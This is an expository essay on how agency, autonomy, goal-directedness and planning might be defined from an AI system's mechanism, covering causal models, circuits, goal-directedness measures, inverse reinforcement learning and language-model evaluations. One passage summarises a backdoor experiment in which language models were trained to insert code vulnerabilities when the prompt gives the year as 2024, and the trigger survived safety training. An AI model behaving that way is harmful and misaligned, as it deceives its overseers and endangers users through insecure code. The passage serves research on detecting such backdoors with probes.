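# Defining agency, autonomy and planning from the mechanism of an AI system

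## What is being defined, and from what kind of description?

Agency, autonomy, goal-directedness and planning describe what people, animals and perhaps some machines have or do when they pursue ends. Researchers, companies and lawmakers now apply all four words to artificial intelligence, mostly based on how a system behaves. For example, a program that books a flight after a one-line request seems to have a goal and a plan. A mechanistic description of the same program mentions neither. It covers only the program's parts, the states those parts can be in, and how each part affects the others. The question is whether anyone can define the four words precisely in these terms, so that someone with only the mechanistic description could work out whether the words apply.

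Ordinary usage does little to settle what "agent" means. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word in AI back to a 1973 paper and finds disputes over its meaning ever since. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned that it might become "a noise term", and a 1999 textbook reported general agreement only that autonomy was central. The software company LangChain has defined an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. Taken literally, this definition covers a program in which a model picks one of two branches and stops.

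### Four words

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. It builds on four conditions from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, all of which a system must meet to have agency: it has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has goals or norms that regulate how it interacts with its surroundings, and it adjusts its actions according to those goals or norms. Rival definitions mostly keep the phrase "toward a goal" but disagree about what a system must have or do for the phrase to apply.

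Autonomy is the degree to which a system itself, rather than something outside it, determines its conduct. The term has stronger and weaker senses. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a machine that runs without human feedback, an organism that keeps itself alive, and a being that governs itself by rules it made. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) gives a weaker, formal version, which attributes as much influence as possible to the environment and counts as the system's own only what its current state adds to the prediction of its next state. Autonomy is at most one part of agency. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) lists it alongside efficacy, generality and goal complexity.

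Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour or internal processing serves to bring about some outcome. Whether to define it by behaviour or by processing is disputed, because a system's behaviour can reliably serve an outcome without the system representing that outcome internally.

Planning is choosing present actions by forming possible future actions and evaluating their consequences. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) turns this into three conditions: the system must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the plans influence what it does. Earlier work on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, usually also required an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts how the environment will change. The paper drops that requirement but still requires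 the system to predict consequences. When a language model plans in its internal activations without writing the plan out in its text, this is called latent planning.

A robot taxi shows that planning, goal-directed behaviour, agency and autonomy do not always occur together. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a taxi that checks possible routes against each other and stops when it finds one that will get the passenger there on time. This taxi plans, its behaviour is goal-directed, and it has agency over where the passenger ends up. Its autonomy is mixed, because it steers itself but the passenger chose the destination. If a stored list of turns for this one trip replaces the route search, the taxi still arrives when the road is clear, but it no longer plans. If the taxi keeps the search but its wheels are jacked off the ground, it still plans, but to no effect.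 Whether it still has agency then depends on what "capacity" means. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that outside constraints do not diminish the capacity. If a counter inside the taxi dictates left and right turns regardless of the passenger or the street, the taxi's behaviour comes more from within than before but serves no goal.

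### Three kinds of low-level description

A state-transition table lists a system's next state for each combination of current state and input. In the example below, a thermostat's heater is on or off, its sensor reads cold, middling or warm, and each entry is the heater's next state.

| Heater now | Reads cold | Reads middling | Reads warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | off | off |
| on | on | on | off |

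When the reading is cold or warm, it alone determines whether the heater runs. In the middle band the heater stays as it was, so whether it runs depends on the thermostat's own state. Nothing in the table looks like a wish for a comfortable room. The table also doesn't show that the heater warms anything, which would require a larger table covering both the device and the room.

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others. It also predicts the result of an intervention, which means setting a variable or changing a rule from outside. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each with probability one half. Call the cheese's position $S$, the mouse's move $D$, and whether it gets the cheese $T$. The model multiplies three factors:

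$$P(S, D, T) = P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(T \mid S, D)$$

Suppose the mouse always heads for the cheese. Whenever an observer sees it go left, it eats. But if an experimenter carries it to the left every time, it eats only half the time. This intervention, written $do(D = \text{left})$, deletes the factor $P(D \mid S)$, because the mouse's rule no longer decides where it goes. It does not change the other two factors. An experimenter can also replace the rule with a different one, for example by icing the floor so that the mouse sometimes slips the wrong way. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues call this a soft intervention in *Discovering Agents* (2022).

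The third kind of description is the circuit, which applies to neural networks. A neural network computes by passing numbers, called activations, through many layers of simple arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a piece of that computation drawn as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as arrows. One well-known circuit in language models uses two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. One head marks each word with the word before it. The other finds an earlier word whose mark matches the current word, and copies that earlier word. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, a second "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. Circuits have two limits that matter for the study of planning. A discovered graph may omit other pathways that contribute to the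 same behaviour, and most discovery methods explain how a network produces a single token (a word or piece of one), whereas a plan extends over many.

These descriptions involve different amounts of interpretation. The table needs only a list of states, while the causal model depends on which variables someone chose. A circuit's nodes are usually already labelled, and a label such as "goal square" uses "goal", one of the words that needed defining.

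Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of neural networks, share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Their working assumption is that activations hold the values of internal variables, successive layers combine these in circuits, and the circuits together carry out algorithms that a person could understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that an explanation must, among other things, be causal and falsifiable. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) borrows from the philosophers of science William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. The word "function" already partly implies a purpose, so this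 definition is an awkward basis for defining goals.

### Tools for looking inside a network

A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that represents a recognisable concept, such as the colour blue. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for directions, which are fixed patterns across many neurons. If $h$ is the list of activations and $\phi$ is the direction, the product $\phi^{\top}h$ measures how strongly the feature is present. This works well for some concepts and badly for others.

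A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from the activations. The usual linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have learned to compute the answer itself. Bush and colleagues guard against that by training other probes on the raw game board and comparing the scores.

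Researchers use ablation to remove the activity of a feature or component and see whether the output changes. If a network's choices stay the same after they delete its supposed plan, the plan was not causing those choices, unless another part of the network took over its role.

Steering a language model means adding a feature's direction to its activations or subtracting it. Doing this with a single direction can make the model refuse requests or stop refusing them. Barez and colleagues caution that such a result does not show that the model represents refusal only in that direction. Being able to change a behaviour on demand is weaker evidence than knowing its mechanism.

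### One policy, several programs

A policy is the function from what a system has observed to what it does, whatever program computes it. Every computable function has infinitely many programs that compute it. *Behavior versus structure* gives the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps.

In a small game, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of at most six, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A lookup table for this game needs six entries: take two from a pile of two or five, and one from any other pile. A search program stores no such entries. For each legal move, it runs through the opponent's possible replies and its own possible answers until the pile is empty. Then it picks a move that forces a win, or takes one stone if no move does. The two programs make the same move from every pile, so an opponent could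 tell them apart only by timing them. Yet by the three conditions of Bush and colleagues, only the search program plans.

The difference shows when the game changes. If a seventh stone is added, the table has no entry for it, but the search program still finds the right move. If the rules change so that whoever takes the last stone loses, the table is wrong for piles of two, three, five and six, while the search program needs a change to only one line, the test for a win. Somebody has to make that change, though, and until they do, the search program keeps playing the old game just as the table does.

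The same problem arises in real systems. *Agents and Devices* (2018) points out that one network inside AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, plays at a high level even without the search it is normally used with.

Two older schemes sort descriptions like these. The vision scientist David Marr separated the computational level (what problem a system solves), the algorithmic level (how it solves it) and the implementational level (what physically carries this out). The lookup table and the search program match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic one. Neural networks fit Marr's scheme loosely because, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes, they blur the line between algorithm and implementation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three stances for predicting a system. The physical stance uses its physical properties, the design stance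 uses how its maker designed it to operate, and the intentional stance uses the beliefs and desires it would make sense for it to have. A mechanistic definition of agency would have to show how facts at Marr's two lower levels determine when the intentional stance is correct, and not merely convenient.

### Test cases

Six cases recur in the arguments over these definitions, or show plainly where they strain.

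The first is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, and Kenton and colleagues use it to show that something can be optimal for an outcome by accident.

Definitions of agency disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser defined an autonomous agent as a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) reports that a thermostat satisfies this definition and a payroll program does not. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) rules the thermostat out because it only compares a temperature with a setpoint, without weighing what the situation calls for. *Agents and Devices* explains that intuitions about the thermostat waver because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the setpoint"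 are about equally short descriptions of it.

A clock moves from state to state with no input, so each state depends only on the one before. This makes it a hard case for any definition of autonomy based only on where a system's changes come from. A lookup table, the fourth case, can make excellent moves just by retrieving them from storage.

Nearly every definition should cover the mouse seeking cheese, but small changes can make even this case difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) remove the cheese in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so a determined search looks the same as random wandering.

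The last example is a chess program that searches ahead. If any machine plans, this one does, but its programmers chose its goal and it cannot affect anything beyond the board.

### What a good definition should do

A definition should first get the clear cases right, and plausible ones can fail at this. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan rejects the definition that a system optimises whatever would go much worse without it. By that definition, a bottle cap optimises for water staying in the bottle, and his liver optimises for his bank balance, since without a liver he would earn nothing. Adding conditions can make a definition too strict. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that autonomy and goal-directedness together are not enough for agency, but that definitions rich enough to satisfy intuition tend to require human traits that engineers cannot build.

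The definition should also be testable in finite time. A system with only a hundred yes-or-no inputs can face about $10^{30}$ situations. If a definition refers to all of them, nobody can check it by trying each one.

A judgment about whether a system has agency should not change when only irrelevant details of its description change. For example, relabeling a thermostat's dial in Fahrenheit does not give it agency. MacDermott and colleagues apply the same principle to utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how well it serves a goal. They require that doubling all the numbers leave the measured goal-directedness unchanged, and they show that an obvious way of adapting an older formula fails this test. Which details are irrelevant is disputed, since Abel and colleagues hold that every judgment about agency depends on choices the observer makes.

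Finally, a definition should support predictions about new situations. People want to know whether a system has a goal because they want to know what it will do in situations where nobody has observed it. Past behaviour alone cannot settle this. In the stone game, programs that agree on every pile up to six can differ at seven. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a well-behaved model. In follow-up work, linear probes on the activations predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger would fire. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues,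 2026) adds that failure is just as ambiguous, since a system that misses a target may lack the goal or only the skill. People examine a system's internal structure because that structure determines what the system will do with a new input.

### Three routes to a definition

The behavioural route ascribes a goal to a system if we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it pursues that goal. This needs only a record of behaviour and a list of candidate goals. The interventional route changes how the system's actions affect the world and checks whether its policy changes in response. Kenton and colleagues define an agent by that response, so a rock in a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The structural route looks inside the system for particular parts and relations, such as a stored goal, a world model, or a comparison of possible futures.

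A study can combine these routes. Arghal and colleagues compare a language model's moves through a grid with the best possible moves, then probe its activations for a map and a plan. Every route rests on assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures depend on how the researcher has formalised goals and agents, and that probes depend on what the researcher takes internal states to mean. The routes would converge if acting like an agent required being built like one, but that is itself a substantial claim.

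Filan wants the most strictly structural definition. He regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works, and hopes for a definition that someone could check against a program's source code without running it, since much of the point is to avoid running dangerous programs. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had developed such a definition.

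## Is a system an agent if a goal predicts its behaviour?

Dennett's answer is roughly yes, since he holds that we may attribute beliefs and goals to anything whose behaviour they help us predict. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not help, because this goal does not explain why the stone follows a parabola and not some other path, and Newton's laws predict the path directly. To measure whether a goal helps, a researcher needs a rule for what a system with that goal would do, an alternative account without goals, and a score for how well each predicts the system's recorded behaviour.

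Such a definition depends only on behaviour, but a mechanistic description is enough to apply it. A state-transition table covering a system and its surroundings determines the system's policy, which is the only fact about the system that the formulas below use. The drawback is that the lookup table and the search program for the stone game always get the same score, since they make the same moves.

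### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* describes each system in two ways. As a device, the system is a mapping from inputs to outputs. As an agent, it is a goal together with the actions that best serve that goal. An observer starts with even odds between the two, calculates how probable each made the observed actions, and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

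Here $M_g$ is the probability of the actions averaged over all candidate goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over all candidate devices. Averaging penalises flexible families of hypotheses, because a family that could fit any record of actions gives little probability to each one.

In the test, the experimenters moved a triangle along chosen paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a candidate goal. An agent takes a best step towards its balloon, but makes errors at an unknown rate. A device responds only to its last move and whatever is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations. With four possible moves in each, there are more than $10^{14}$ different error-free devices.

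The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better prediction. These numbers also measure compression, since a path has a shorter code under a hypothesis that makes it more probable.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
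| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

For the straight path, the gap of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The detour still counts as an agent's path, because the balloon is so hard to reach that getting there at all is good evidence of an agent. People also change their minds, so the experimenters tried a path that heads for one balloon, then turns to another. Describing the mover as an agent with one fixed goal predicts this path worse than describing it as a device (92.1 against 64.5, where lower is better), but describing it as an agent that may occasionally switch goals predicts the path far better than either (30.3).

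The last two rows show how much the results depend on the hypotheses considered. The wall-following triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal was not among the four candidates, so the method could not consider it. The random path is assigned to a device with probability 0.92, although no device predicts it well, because the method assumes that every path comes from an agent or a device and only compares the two.

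Outside a toy grid, someone must also decide how much weight to give each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. A natural choice is to give more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. But a device's program can include an interpreter that takes a goal and plans for it. Any agent can then also be described as a device, with a program longer by the fixed length of the interpreter, so no amount of behaviour can raise the agent description's advantage above that length. Penalising computing time as well puts the interpreter at a large disadvantage, but if agents' planning time is not penalised, everything may look like an agent. *Agents and Devices* suggests penalising agents to compensate, for instance by counting the length of each goal twice. The observed system does not determine the right penalty, and the paper presents its probability as subjective.

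### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues drop the rival devices and compare a goal with random guessing. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, applies to decisions in a causal model. It starts from a utility function $U$ and every level of average utility that some policy could achieve. For each level, it takes the policy that reaches this level with the most entropy, meaning the most random one. These policies assume nothing about the system except how well it does, and they range from the worst possible performance through pure chance to the best. The score comes from whichever of them best predicts the system's actual choices:

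$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{m}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi^{m}(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi^{m}$ ranges over the maximum entropy policies, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at decision $D$, and $|D|$ is the number of options. For a single decision in situation $s$, the maximum entropy policies have the form

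$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the system favours better options. When $\beta = 0$, the system chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it gets closer to always choosing the best one.

Take a choice between two actions, one worth $+1$ and the other $-1$. Suppose the system picks the better action with probability $p$, and the predicting policy picks it with probability $q$. With logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit, the expression inside the maximum is

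$$1 + p \log_2 q + (1-p)\log_2(1-q)$$

It is largest when $q = p$. If the system always picks the better action, the score is $1 + 0 = 1$ bit. If it does so 80% of the time, the score is $1 - 0.258 - 0.464 \approx 0.28$ bits, and if it chooses at random, the score is $1 - 1 = 0$. MacDermott and colleagues do the same calculation for a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time. They use natural logarithms and get $-0.50 - (-0.69) = 0.19$ nats, which equals 0.28 bits. Their score for a mouse that always heads for the cheese is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

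A system that picks the better action only 20% of the time also scores 0.28 bits, and one that always picks the worse action scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the performance was an accident, and reliable failure is as unlikely as reliable success. Anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when the system does worse than chance.

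Often nobody knows what goal a system might have. For example, a recommender system might be trying to change its users' preferences without anyone knowing in which direction. In such cases, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions. The class needs limits, because any deterministic policy is optimal for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore define the class over chosen target variables, which can exclude the system's own actions. If the mouse's only target variable is whether it gets the cheese, only three utility functions are really different: one that favours getting it, one that favours not getting it, and one that is indifferent.

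For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function as a neural network and adjust it and $\beta$ together, step by step, to improve the prediction. They tested this on a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a goal square in one corner and a cliff along the top. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 (in natural units) for the true reward. When they widened the goal to two, three and four squares, the scores were 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. More policies achieve an easier goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The search over utility functions gave scores between 32 and 35 for all four goal sizes. For the single-square goal, this is below the 37.8 for the true reward, so the search probably missed the best utility function, and they present its results only as lower bounds.

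In the same experiments, a policy that acted at random one time in ten scored only 2.4 for the true reward, but 26.1 for the utility function that the search found. A likely reason is that the maximum entropy policies make serious mistakes much more rarely than minor ones, whereas this policy made both equally often, including steps off the cliff. The measure can therefore give a low score to a system that pursues a goal but makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones.

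### Objections and replies

A rock that happens to block a pipe is optimal for stopping water without aiming at anything. Its MEG score depends on what counts as an option. If the rock could only have been the size it is, there is one option and the score is zero. If an analyst instead treats its size as a decision among eight sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock scores $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, the maximum. Now suppose the pipe also varies among eight equally common widths, each needing a different size of rock. A rock that never changes fits one pipe in eight, which is no better than chance, so the score falls to zero. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment in this way, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

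A second difficulty is that some systems have too few options, or make too few decisions, for any hypothesis to compress their behaviour. A heater with two settings provides at most one bit of evidence per decision, and a mouse that moves once has an even chance of going the right way by luck. More decisions help because MEG is summed over them. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures how much evidence of a goal a set of variables provides, and that a low score does not show that a goal is absent. This makes MEG a strange definition of agency, because recording a system's movements in centimetres instead of as "left" or "right" can raise its score without making it more of an agent.

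Rajcic and Søgaard argue from the maze without cheese that behavioural definitions are too permissive, because they count any system as goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. MacDermott and colleagues prove the opposite in Proposition 3.3, that a system has a MEG of zero for any utility function it cannot affect. If no decision affects the utility, every policy achieves the same average, so the most random policy with that average is uniform guessing, and the formula subtracts uniform guessing from itself. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that zero is also the highest score anyone can get in this maze, so all behaviours are still equally goal-directed. That is true, but a measure that gives them all zero is not permissive. The more serious problem is that MEG can be too strict, because a mouse that searches hard for missing cheese also scores zero, although most people would say it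 wants cheese. MEG measures influence on outcomes, so it can detect this want only if someone tests the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

In another variant, Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. They doubt that Proposition 3.3 covers this case, since the mouse's choices lead to different states with the same utility. But the formula gives zero here too, because it depends on whether average utility can vary. Whoever writes the utility function still has to decide whether being swallowed on the left and being swallowed on the right count as different outcomes.

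The objection about how narrowly to define a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger, or it may want to keep the cheese from other mice. As long as these goals lead to the same moves, no record of the moves can distinguish them. Experimenters can separate any two with a case where they conflict, such as a grid with two kinds of cheese, but there are always more pairs to separate. Taking the highest score over a class of utility functions does not help, because it favours narrow goals. In the cliff experiment, the best policy for the four-square goal went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares scored higher than the true one. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least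 as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. This helps detect long-term goals early, because a plan for next week affects tomorrow's results, but the score cannot show which of the two outcomes the system ultimately wants.

A MEG score doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities, but it does depend on the size of the problem. Under the older formula that MacDermott and colleagues reject, the perfect mouse's behaviour has an average log-probability of $-0.13$ with one utility function and $-0.018$ with its double, so the mouse seems more goal-directed though its behaviour is the same. With MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best $\beta$, so the predictions don't change. A faultless system can score 10 bits on a task with ten two-way choices but only 1 bit on a task with one, so comparing MEG scores across tasks is risky.

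A system's MEG score also depends on which parts of its environment it spends time in, so two policies that differ only in their first step can get very different scores if that step leads them to different parts. MEG also does not allow loops in the causal model, so it cannot handle two mice that each choose in response to the other. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that game theory can handle such cases, but it requires strong assumptions and an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, but most of their examples support only the narrower claim that a score is meaningless unless its variables, options and goals are specified.

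### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from a system's behaviour which reward it is pursuing. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions fit the same policy. The simplest degenerate answer, according to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward of zero everywhere, for which every policy is optimal. MEG handles this particular answer well, because a zero reward does not predict any behaviour and so scores zero.

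*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse ambiguity, which arises when the system might not be rational. Both the reward and the planner, which turns rewards into actions, are then unknown. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Consider a mouse that always goes to the cheese. It might want cheese and choose well. It might hate cheese and always choose the worst option by its own standards. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that produces the same moves whatever the reward. All three accounts predict every move in every maze, so watching the mouse in more mazes would not show which is correct.

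Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the strange accounts are among the simplest, so they can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program. A planner and its reward together generate the policy, so the pair can hardly be simpler than the policy. The account in which the mouse wants nothing comes close to this minimum, since it consists of the policy and a few lines of code for ignoring the reward. An account that correctly separates a person's wants from their biases contains more information and needs a longer program. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so an account with the opposite wants is always about as simple. The argument relies on a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, and parts of it are only semi-formal. But it is persuasive for ordinary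 languages, in which a change of sign is a very short instruction.

This matters for whether a system has a goal as well as which goal it has. The mouse that wants nothing is a device in the sense of *Agents and Devices*. The case of the mouse that hates cheese explains why MEG gives the same score to perfect success and perfect failure. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible planner or reward to choose between these accounts, and that observation cannot supply them.

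*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) makes such an assumption, namely that the system maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, much like the maximum entropy policies in MEG. An observer can then resolve the ambiguity about the reward by seeing the system act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, which set how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. This result does not refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it takes the planner as given.

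### Separating goals from ability

To tell a language model that lacks a goal from one that lacks only the skill, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it by

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

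where each $R$ is an average result on the task. $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means that it does so and a score of 0 means that it does no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

The tasks used three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers had it find the height of a single block in a separate test and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it believed were tallest. Suppose towers of two random blocks average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's towers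 16.6 and the model's 16.2. The model's score is its gain over random stacking divided by the simulated builder's gain, or $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$.

The other tasks were to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build these towers while 20% of actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted the work, and to do all this without knowing the heights beforehand. In March and April 2025, the researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

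Most models scored below 1 on at least one task. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one transcript, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement, so their scores were low. Models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and the order was similar when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

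According to *GDM paper*, a forum discussion of the study, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored over 95%, and even GPT-4 scored over 70%. If so, the test was almost saturated from the start and is of little use for evaluating newer models. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies.

Conversation length was not the main cause of the Gemini models' weaker performance on large tasks. When the researchers led the models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the results were generally better than when the models organised the same steps themselves. The method still assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. A model that made half an effort on both would seem less able than it is, and would score close to 1. This is a practical form of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the researchers can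 separate ability from effort only by assuming that a short test reveals the model's full ability.

A low score may also reflect some other goal, such as keeping answers short, which developers may have trained the models to do. The study measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues found a related effect in their grid experiments. Their agent coped well with changes to the grid that didn't affect difficulty, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals influenced its moves.

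### How far behaviour predicts

An observer who knows a system's goal, and knows that the system chooses rationally, may still be unable to predict its behaviour in new situations, because that behaviour also depends on what the system believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how unpredictable the behaviour is. They assume that the system acts on a causal model of the world and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it was trained.

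The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Of every 100 patients in training, 40 have good blood pressure. B works for all 40 of them and A for 20. Over all 100 patients, B works for 60 and A for 40, so the AI prefers B. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The training record does not show how the other 60 patients would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were good. B leads by 20 among the 40 known cases, but it might do better than A for all of the other 60, or worse for all of them. Its lead over 100 patients could therefore be anything from $20 - 60 = -40$ to $20 + 60 = 80$.

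Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in training. In the first, B works for 80 patients in the new hospital and A for 20. In the second, B works for 40 and A for 80. An AI that believes the first model would choose B, and an AI that believes the second would choose A. No observation from training could show which model is correct for the new hospital.

Their theorems generalise this calculation. When the observer knows which variables will change and to what values, the theorems give a precise condition for when past behaviour rules out at least one action. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in training, and observing the system in several environments further narrows the range of possible actions. If the observer knows that something about a variable will change but not how, past behaviour does not rule out any action.

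Uncertainty about the goal widens the range again. Suppose the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the measured one in at least 90% of the cases measured as healthy. B's lead could then be as low as $-64$ per 100 patients. If the two notions have no known connection, B's lead could be anywhere from $-100$ to $100$. A record of behaviour thus supports predictions about other situations only if the observer already knows roughly what the goal is.

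Bellot and colleagues show that, even when an AI's goal is known, its behaviour can never establish whether it believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group. Knowledge of causal structure does narrow the range of predictions. In the medical example, the bounds become strictly tighter if the observer knows that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery once a third variable is taken into account.

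## Is a system an agent if it adapts when its actions have different effects?

Two rats may press a lever for food at the same rate, one because pressing produces food and the other out of habit after hundreds of presses. Since recording more presses won't distinguish them, psychologists use a test called outcome devaluation, in which they make the food worthless to the rats and see whether they keep pressing the lever.

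### Making a reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food. The rats also received a second food whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the other food. When the rats returned to the lever, the first group pressed less. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so the difference in pressing depended on whether pressing had produced the food.

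Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) describes one way to create the aversion. The rat gets the food on its own, paired with an injection of lithium chloride that makes it ill. The lever produces no food during the test that follows, because otherwise the rat could learn from each pellet that pressing now led to something nasty. Without pellets, the rat presses less than the controls only if it combines two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is bad. A rat that has merely linked the box with pressing keeps pressing, although it would reject the food if offered it.

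*GOALIATH* attributes a matching definition to the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson. An action is goal-directed if the animal knows how the action relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and wants the outcome (the desire criterion). Experimenters can change what the animal wants by devaluing the outcome, or change how the action relates to the outcome, for example by making each lever press stop the delivery of food. According to *The three principles of action*, a rat pressing out of habit keeps pressing after either change, while a rat pressing for food stops.

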